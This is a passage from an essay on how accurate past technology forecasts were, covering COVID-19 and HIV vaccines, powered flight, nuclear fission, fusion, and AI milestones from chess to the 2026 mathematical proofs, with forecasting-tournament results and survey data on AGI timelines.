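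Early manufacturing explains one of the largest errors in the McAndrew study. In July, the pooled median forecasts implied about five months between the first approval and the 100,000th recipient, but in December the United States reached 100,000 recipients within a week of its first injection.

Backing many vaccines also improved the odds that at least one would work. Dattani notes that only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. By July 2020, companies were testing at least 22 COVID vaccines in people. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Their chances weren't independent, since most targeted the same spike protein, but 10% would still have been far too low a forecast for at least one success.

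Finally, the pandemic made the trials quick. A large vaccine trial has to run until enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer gave half of about 43,000 people the vaccine and half a placebo. By mid-November, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had fallen ill, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect those 170 cases. In the spring, forecasters couldn't be sure that infections would stay high. Dattani says the odds improved over the summer partly because it became clear that the virus was still spreading widely.

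### The doses promised for 2020

The vaccines were late by the standard of the official delivery targets. In May 2020 Moncef Slaoui, the head of Operation Warp Speed, said he was confident of delivering a few hundred million doses by the end of the year. In July Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told reporters to expect "tens of millions of doses" at the time of the first approval, according to Fortune (2020). The first American shipment, in mid-December, contained about 2.9 million. By then officials had cut their goal to vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, and they vaccinated about 2.8 million.

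AstraZeneca, which was developing the Oxford vaccine, missed its forecast by more. Kahn reports that the company said it could begin delivering hundreds of millions of doses by the end of September if regulators gave emergency approval. *Cardiovascular Complications Associated with COVID-19 and Potential Therapeutic Strategies* mentions an expected 30 million doses for Britain alone by September. But AstraZeneca had to pause its trial that month after a participant fell ill. Britain authorised the vaccine only on 30 December, and the United States never authorised it.

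The next American target was much easier. Biden promised 100 million doses in his first 100 days. The country was already giving nearly a million doses a day when he took office, so meeting the target required little more than keeping up the pace. It reached 100 million on day 58. Biden then doubled the target, and the country met that early too.

Slaoui and AstraZeneca had reasons to sound confident, as do the fusion companies that give dates for net electricity. McDonnell and colleagues had noted that most vaccine forecasts came from governments or developers, all with strong incentives to show progress. A reader who discounted such promises for that reason in the summer of 2020 would have correctly doubted the number of doses but been wrong to doubt the date of the first authorisation.

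### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. This was a target for starting trials, though people often quote it as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial in humans began in 1987, so her target wasn't far off. More than 42 years after the announcement, there is still no approved HIV vaccine.

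The most successful HIV vaccine trial enrolled about 16,000 volunteers in Thailand and reported results in 2009. Over roughly three and a half years, 51 people in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group caught HIV. The efficacy was 1 − 51/74, or 31%, which was too low for a licence. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial recorded more cases than this in under four months. Several large HIV vaccine trials since the Thai trial have found no clear benefit.

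Vaccine development can be slow because of the virus itself, as well as slow trials. Most people who catch COVID-19 recover, so a vaccine can aim to train the same immune response in advance. Patients almost never clear HIV, so vaccine developers have no natural response to copy. HIV also mutates very rapidly, while coronaviruses have enzymes that correct most of their copying errors. Dattani argues that scientists knew most of this about the new virus by March 2020. If so, a forecaster that spring had good reasons to expect a COVID vaccine much sooner than the history of HIV would suggest. Those reasons supported optimism that a vaccine would work, but they weren't enough to predict that it would arrive in December.

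## Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Most forecasts of the COVID-19 vaccine were wrong by months, but some famous forecasts about powered flight and nuclear energy were wrong by decades. Two of these came from the men who later built the first working machines. Writers on AI often cite these stories to warn against trusting experts who say a technology is far off, though the sources don't support all of the details.

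### The Wrights and the New York Times

Wilbur Wright is the only source for the story that in 1901 he told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces it to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when the Aéro-Club de France awarded him a gold medal. Wright said that the brothers were flying two years later, and that the shock had kept him from making predictions ever since. He was famous by the time of the speech, and was telling a joke at his own expense about a conversation seven years earlier. The story is plausible enough, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated. But they built a wind tunnel that autumn, got better lift figures, and had a much better glider the next year. Wright's "50 years" may have reflected a bad mood more than a considered estimate.

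The New York Times was even more pessimistic. On 9 October 1903, shortly after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed to launch a piloted flying machine, it published an editorial quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*. The newspaper supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve into a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, so mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The title of the Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* is the margin by which they beat the lower estimate.

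This was a journalist's sarcasm about one machine, hardly an expert forecast. The journalist was right, though. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* points out that the machine flew only years later, and barely, after another aviator had redesigned it. A second editorial, quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), advised Langley on 10 December to find a better use for his time.

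On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* dates the first practical aeroplane to October 1905, when their third machine could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. They then stopped flying until 1908, when they first flew in public. By any of these dates, flight came more than 40 years ahead of Wilbur's forecast.

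The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a better example of an expert who was wrong. He considered it practically proved that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* cited this view after Harry Atwood flew between those cities in 1911. Newcomb's claim was false even though it covered only known means, because Atwood's aeroplane was made of wood, cloth and wire and had a petrol engine.

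Other people were much more hopeful. Octave Chanute, a successful engineer, took up flying machines as a hobby after he retired and greatly influenced the Wrights. John Lienhard of the University of Houston, reading an aeronautical journal from January 1903, found intense activity in the field but no mention of the Wrights. But optimists had been wrong about flight for decades. In 1842 the English inventor William Henson patented a steam-driven passenger aeroplane, and his backers published pictures of it flying above the pyramids, although even his model could not stay in the air. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's enormous steam machine lifted off its track, broke a guard rail and came down damaged. A pessimist who said in 1850 that flight was 50 years away would have been wrong by only about three years.

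### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the next day's Times (reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011), he said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine". Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version that applies only to the means and knowledge then available. In another version, from a biography, Rutherford believes that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The wording matters because the claim was true only of the means and knowledge available in 1933.

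Rutherford had good reasons for the limited claim. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for particles), far more than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. Even at 20,000 electronvolts per proton, the lowest energy Rutherford mentioned in a 1936 lecture, the beam would have used more than 100,000 times the energy the splits released.

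In that lecture he also said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them cheaply. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford had long suspected this and discouraged talk of atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. If so, the moonshine remark wasn't an honest forecast and is weak evidence about experts' foresight. Jenkin's view has some support, since around 1930 Rutherford told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues find this hard to interpret. But Rutherford also expressed doubts in private. He wrote to an old friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly.

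### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street at Southampton Row when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could release four, and so on. In a large enough mass, the process would sustain itself. About 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

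People usually date Szilard's idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* does. Szilard was less precise, placing it "about the time" of the meeting in his recollections and in the autumn in a 1960 draft, *England 1933*. Badash and colleagues describe a visit to Rutherford at which Szilard proposed a different chain reaction, using charged particles. Szilard told a friend that he was thrown out of the office, and Badash and colleagues suggest that he may have turned to neutrons only after this visit. The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when he began filing patent applications. The popular story that he had the idea within a day of Rutherford's speech may be true, but the evidence for it is weak.

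Szilard still needed an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because of an error in the published mass of helium, and later indium. Other physicists showed little interest. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned his patent, and asked to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process Frisch named fission. Szilard, who had just given up on chain reactions after believing in them for five years, heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

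### Fermi's 10 per cent

Szilard thought that fission would probably release neutrons, and he wanted any such result kept secret from Germany. He sent this message to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, through their colleague Isidor Rabi at Columbia University. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". This account is Szilard's own memory of the conversation, taped around 1960, two decades later.

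In early 1939, nobody had measured whether fission released neutrons. Fermi had already thought that it might, and he set up an experiment to test the idea. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and Fermi's experiment soon confirmed the result. This important new evidence came only about a month after Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent. In any case, about one in ten events given a 10 per cent chance should happen.

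Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so a chain reaction needs at least 40% of them to split another nucleus. The rest can escape or be absorbed. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. On 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, a pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago sustained a chain reaction. It produced almost no power. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, more than twenty years after the speech.

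### What Yudkowsky and Russell infer

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses these stories to argue against postponing work on AI safety until AGI is visibly close. He argues that no sign will ever make it clear to everyone that AGI is close. He writes that important technologies very often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. His examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939. He also believes that Fermi later said usable energy from fission was 50 years off, but admits he has no citation. He uses Rutherford for a separate point, that experts tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with their present tools.

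Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" often just means "I don't see how to do it", and that people can feel this way two years before success as easily as fifty years before. So experts' feeling that AGI is far away doesn't show that it is. He doesn't conclude that AGI is near, and he accepts that people also called flight decades away when it really was.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more modest claim. According to The Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, a summary of his book, he uses Rutherford and Szilard to argue that breakthroughs are unpredictable and that it is unsafe to assume general AI is impossible or very distant. He has also suggested that an authoritative denial may sometimes come only hours before the insight that refutes it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he writes, "We cannot insure against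 future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity." This is an argument for precaution, and it would still hold if Szilard's insight had come six months after Rutherford's denial, because it needs only one example of a confident denial that failed.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a newer version of the Fermi story that is less careful with the history. It goes from the London street to Fermi's "Nuts!" without mentioning the five years in between or the discovery of fission. It also says Fermi doubted almost until his own pile worked, whereas the 2017 essay says he had stopped by the last three months. It concludes that even a great expert's first intuition can be a poor guide to drastic change, but rejects the broader lesson that every remote danger deserves attention.

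### How much the stories can show

Yudkowsky's claim is about how often experts doubted technologies that were about to arrive. A forecaster of AGI needs to know how often technologies that experts doubt are about to arrive, which can be a very different figure. If experts doubted every technology until the last moment, and only one in fifty of those they doubted arrived within a few years, the first figure would be 100% and the second 2%.

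A comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out that someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Suppose each of a hundred technologies likewise has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait is 50 years, and a forecaster who says so every year is correct. Yet about four of the hundred will arrive within two years, each with a story like Wilbur Wright's, and about 13 will still not have arrived after a century. People who remember only the four are selecting on the outcome, and will think the forecaster was foolish.

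Badash and colleagues found optimists throughout the long debate over atomic energy. From the early 1900s, Frederick Soddy, Rutherford's former collaborator, expected people to harness the atom. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were among the doubters, and Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to get more remote as knowledge advanced. Someone who predicted every January from 1903 to 1942 that there would be no working reactor within five years would have been right 35 times and wrong five times. But for someone worried about atomic bombs, the five wrong predictions mattered more than the 35 right ones, which is Russell's point.

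Expert opinion began to change more than three years before the reactor. On 25 January 1939, after confirming fission at Columbia, John Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" By the end of April, German officials had decided to secure all the uranium in the country, and the British government was trying to buy Belgium's. Yudkowsky argues that people at the time couldn't tell which signs mattered, and there was plenty of disagreement. A Washington newspaper reported that fission had no present significance as a source of power, and Bohr thought a bomb impossible because separating the uranium would take "the entire efforts of a country". But the discovery of fission quickly changed many experts' minds, and anyone following them would have had some warning.

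Fusion came out of the same physics. In 1922 the British scientist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. In 1934 Rutherford and two colleagues fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in the laboratory, four years before anyone recognised fission. Yet fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years. A neutron can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, and each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so a fusion reactor has to keep its fuel extremely hot. Rutherford's moonshine remark applied to both fission and fusion. Fission power proved it wrong within about twenty years, but there is still no fusion power station more than ninety years later.

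## AI milestones that came early or late

Unlike the famous doubters of flight and nuclear energy, who were too pessimistic, the founders of AI were too optimistic. Their failed predictions are one reason people compare AI with fusion. In the past decade or so, though, forecasters have often underestimated AI.

### The founders' predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that he and his colleague Allen Newell expected that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon and Newell had recently helped write a program that proved theorems from a logic textbook.

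IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, nearly 30 years after the deadline. The theorem was about as late, if we generously count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. If that theorem is too minor to count, the prediction wasn't met until 2026, almost 60 years late.

In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". His deadline was 1985, and the prediction has still not come true in 2026, if only because robots can't do every kind of manual work. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline passed in 1997, but Minsky didn't say what would count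 as a solution.

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This came true a little over twenty years late. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2024, people who had chatted with the language model GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54% of the time.

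These errors are about as large as those of fusion's early enthusiasts, but the chess champion, the theorem and Turing's machine eventually arrived, while fusion power has not.

### Driverless cars

Companies also expected driverless cars too soon. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised to have large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride services by 2021. That October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

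Brin's forecast was the closest. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years later than he predicted. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with roughly 3,000 cars. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car, and has never had close to a million robotaxis.

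Driverless cars work, and a resident of Phoenix can reasonably say they arrived years ago. But most of the forecasts were about how many there would be, and those forecasts were badly wrong.

### Hinton on radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, by 2021, though he added that it might take ten, which would be November 2026.

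The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists this prediction as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. That label is a little unfair, because Hinton was predicting how well software would perform and only giving advice about jobs. The advice was bad, though. American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 radiology training places in 2025, even though regulators had by then cleared hundreds of AI products for the field.

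The prediction about performance is harder to judge. Software can match or beat radiologists at some image-reading tasks, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, compare them with a patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

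### Amodei on code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (March 2026).

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the forecast had not come true by either date. In April 2025, the heads of Google and Microsoft put the share of AI-written code at their own companies at around 30%, and the share was lower at most businesses. AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90% forecast as missed. In October 2025, however, Amodei said it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. By 2026, it was roughly true of the leading AI companies.

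By early September 2026 the Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked four of those five as missed. The other two misses are Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. (Altman had said only that they might, and some companies did put agents to work.) One success in five isn't a reliable base rate, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and the people who make those tend to predict a lot.

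### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters without a commercial interest have tended to expect AI milestones later than they came. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading program for the board game Go, guessed that computers might need ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. Coulom's guess is weak evidence of a wider tendency, since it is a single example and he had said he didn't like making predictions.

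The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has much better evidence. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about the near and distant future. Eighty-nine were superforecasters and 80 were experts, mostly on the dangers under discussion: AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. They wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who were right about the next few years held any particular view of the long run.

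By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of these were about tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
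| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who attempt six problems over two days. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, and an OpenAI model reached the same standard. Even people who followed AI closely had thought this unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%.

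Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so missing them was closer to one large error about language models than to four separate errors. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about one chance in 32,000 of getting all four. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants hadn't seen the investment boom that followed.

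The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may not have been because they knew more. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and in AI the faster forecast happened to be closer. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

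Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that the rules had an advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous participants thought AI or anything else would be by 2100, so the results don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

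### Forecasts for 2025

A newer round of forecasts was more accurate. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
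| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
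| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents were hardly typical, since most had found the survey through the AI Digest's posts and newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A more sceptical group might have thought the same scores came early. But within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

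The survey respondents' worst error was underestimating revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if they had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did.

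Forecasters may be falling behind again. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public's median forecast was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4 hours, but that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

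### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing AI panel, LEAP, how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

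On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether a smooth flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, can ever break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found a case in which it does after 88 hours, and that the proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

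Many of the panel's sceptics relied on the base rate of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years. Others thought that these problems needed deep new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One mathematician said that olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers spending an afternoon on known methods, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. These points were all true of past mathematics, but they were a poor guide to what thousands of agents could do.

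Some of the low figures reflected the Clay Institute's prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many panellists thought this made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) confirms that nobody had claimed the money by December 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) may stay open even longer because it has stricter criteria, requiring an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

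On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis was also proved. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians checked every step with several programs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) collects forecasts made shortly before the proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Even after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

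That 10% covered only a few months, so it is not a serious error in itself. Tao's guess was off by 24 years, but it was a remark in conversation. AI was also not the only route to a proof. For months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft written without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it.

The pace of AI's progress in mathematics is harder to dismiss. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people were mocking the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. The olympiad gold medal and the Riemann proof were sixteen months apart. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt was annoyed by what he considered hype and bet in March 2025 that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a top journal. The bet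 ran until 2030, but Litt had conceded by August 2026.

### How surveyed dates have moved

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, but surveys show how they have changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two large surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

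In one year, the expected wait shrank from 38 years to 24, whereas the expected wait for a demonstration fusion plant hardly shortened in three decades. The researchers evidently thought the 2060 estimate had been too late, though the change doesn't prove that 2047 is right. The change also differs from a pattern reported in earlier studies, in which people put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked.

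The same surveys asked some researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable. The median answer moved from 2164 to 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for every task. Both versions of the question told people to think about feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap is better evidence of how strongly wording affects the answers than of a long delay between invention and use.

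Forecasts on Metaculus moved further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for an easier version of AGI. The LEAP experts, surveyed in the spring of 2026, gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Their later date doesn't mean that opinion has swung back, because LEAP asked when most of its own panel would agree that AGI exists, and its definition requires a system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals in every office job at no more than five times the cost. LEAP's experts and superforecasters also estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and both groups raised their estimates slightly.

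### Tests early, deployment late?

This record is popularly summarized as AI passing tests early and reaching practical use late. Epoch AI quotes a version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

AI has tended to pass tests ahead of forecast only in recent years. It passed the most famous test, chess, nearly 30 years late, and it was also late to pass Turing's test. Success at Go, the tournament's benchmarks and the Millennium problems came early, but by 2025 the optimists in the AI Digest survey were forecasting test scores about right.

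Driverless cars, radiology and code support the part of the claim about deployment, but revenue is a large exception. Customers pay $30 billion a year for AI, which suggests they find it useful as well as impressive, and revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts had predicted. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues contrast this speed with the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains lagged adoption by two to four decades. But revenue and user numbers don't measure how much work AI is doing, so a defender of the claim could argue that deep changes to how people work are still running late.

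Most of the deployment milestones that came late had been forecast by people who ran the companies involved, while most of the test results that came early had been forecast by academics, superforecasters and other outsiders. Some of the apparent difference between tests and deployment may therefore be a difference between sellers' and outsiders' forecasts, as with fusion and solar power.

Separating the two would require the same people to forecast both. The AI Digest survey did this and found the reverse pattern, with test scores roughly on time and revenue early. Forecasts by company leaders are a rougher check. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so in a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it about two months after his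 later date. His timing was nearly right, although he expected his own team to solve it. Ford's and Musk's forecasts about cars were off by years, so the comparison fits the popular claim.

The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that AI has arrived later than forecast where it has to take over a whole job in the physical world or a regulated profession, but generally not where a company can sell the software over the internet and let customers decide how to use it. A mathematical proof is finished once the proof checker Lean accepts it, while a driverless car has to handle almost everything that can happen on a road, and its operator then needs permission to expand to the next city.

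If the narrower version holds, the comparison with fusion is a reason to discount forecasts that AI will soon replace most drivers or doctors. It is a much weaker reason to discount forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because AI passed recent tests early and fusion mostly didn't reach its milestones early. Solar power's famous record is in deployment, and the closest match in AI is revenue. Recent history supports citing solar to predict that AI will keep passing tests ahead of forecast, but anyone who cites it to predict the rapid automation of whole professions has to explain why radiologists are still in demand.

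Which comparison fits therefore depends partly on what a forecaster means by AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when it is widely used and when it measurably changes the economy. A forecast that some laboratory will have a system matching people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 is closer to the forecasts about olympiads and proofs, while a forecast that such systems will be doing most paid work by then is closer to the ones about driverless cars.

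## How often technologies arrive early

Flight, fission and the COVID-19 vaccines are famous partly because they surprised people, so they can't show how often such surprises happen. Estimating a base rate requires a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. Several such lists exist, but the rates they produce differ, largely because their compilers used different criteria for deciding whether a forecast had come true.

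### Five projects from 1990

In their history of the genome project, Collins and colleagues list the project with four other large science projects that the American government was planning or building around 1990, and give the projected cost and completion date of each. Among them were the Earth Observing System, a set of satellites for studying the climate, and the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas.

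| Project | Projected cost | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station Freedom | $30 billion | 1999 | Redesigned in 1993 as the International Space Station, which cost far more; first long-term crew in 2000, main assembly complete in 2011 |
| Earth Observing System | $17 billion | 2000 | NASA cut the budget by more than half and launched the three main satellites in 1999, 2002 and 2004 |
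| Superconducting Super Collider | $11 billion | 1999 | Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion | 2005 | Finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars |
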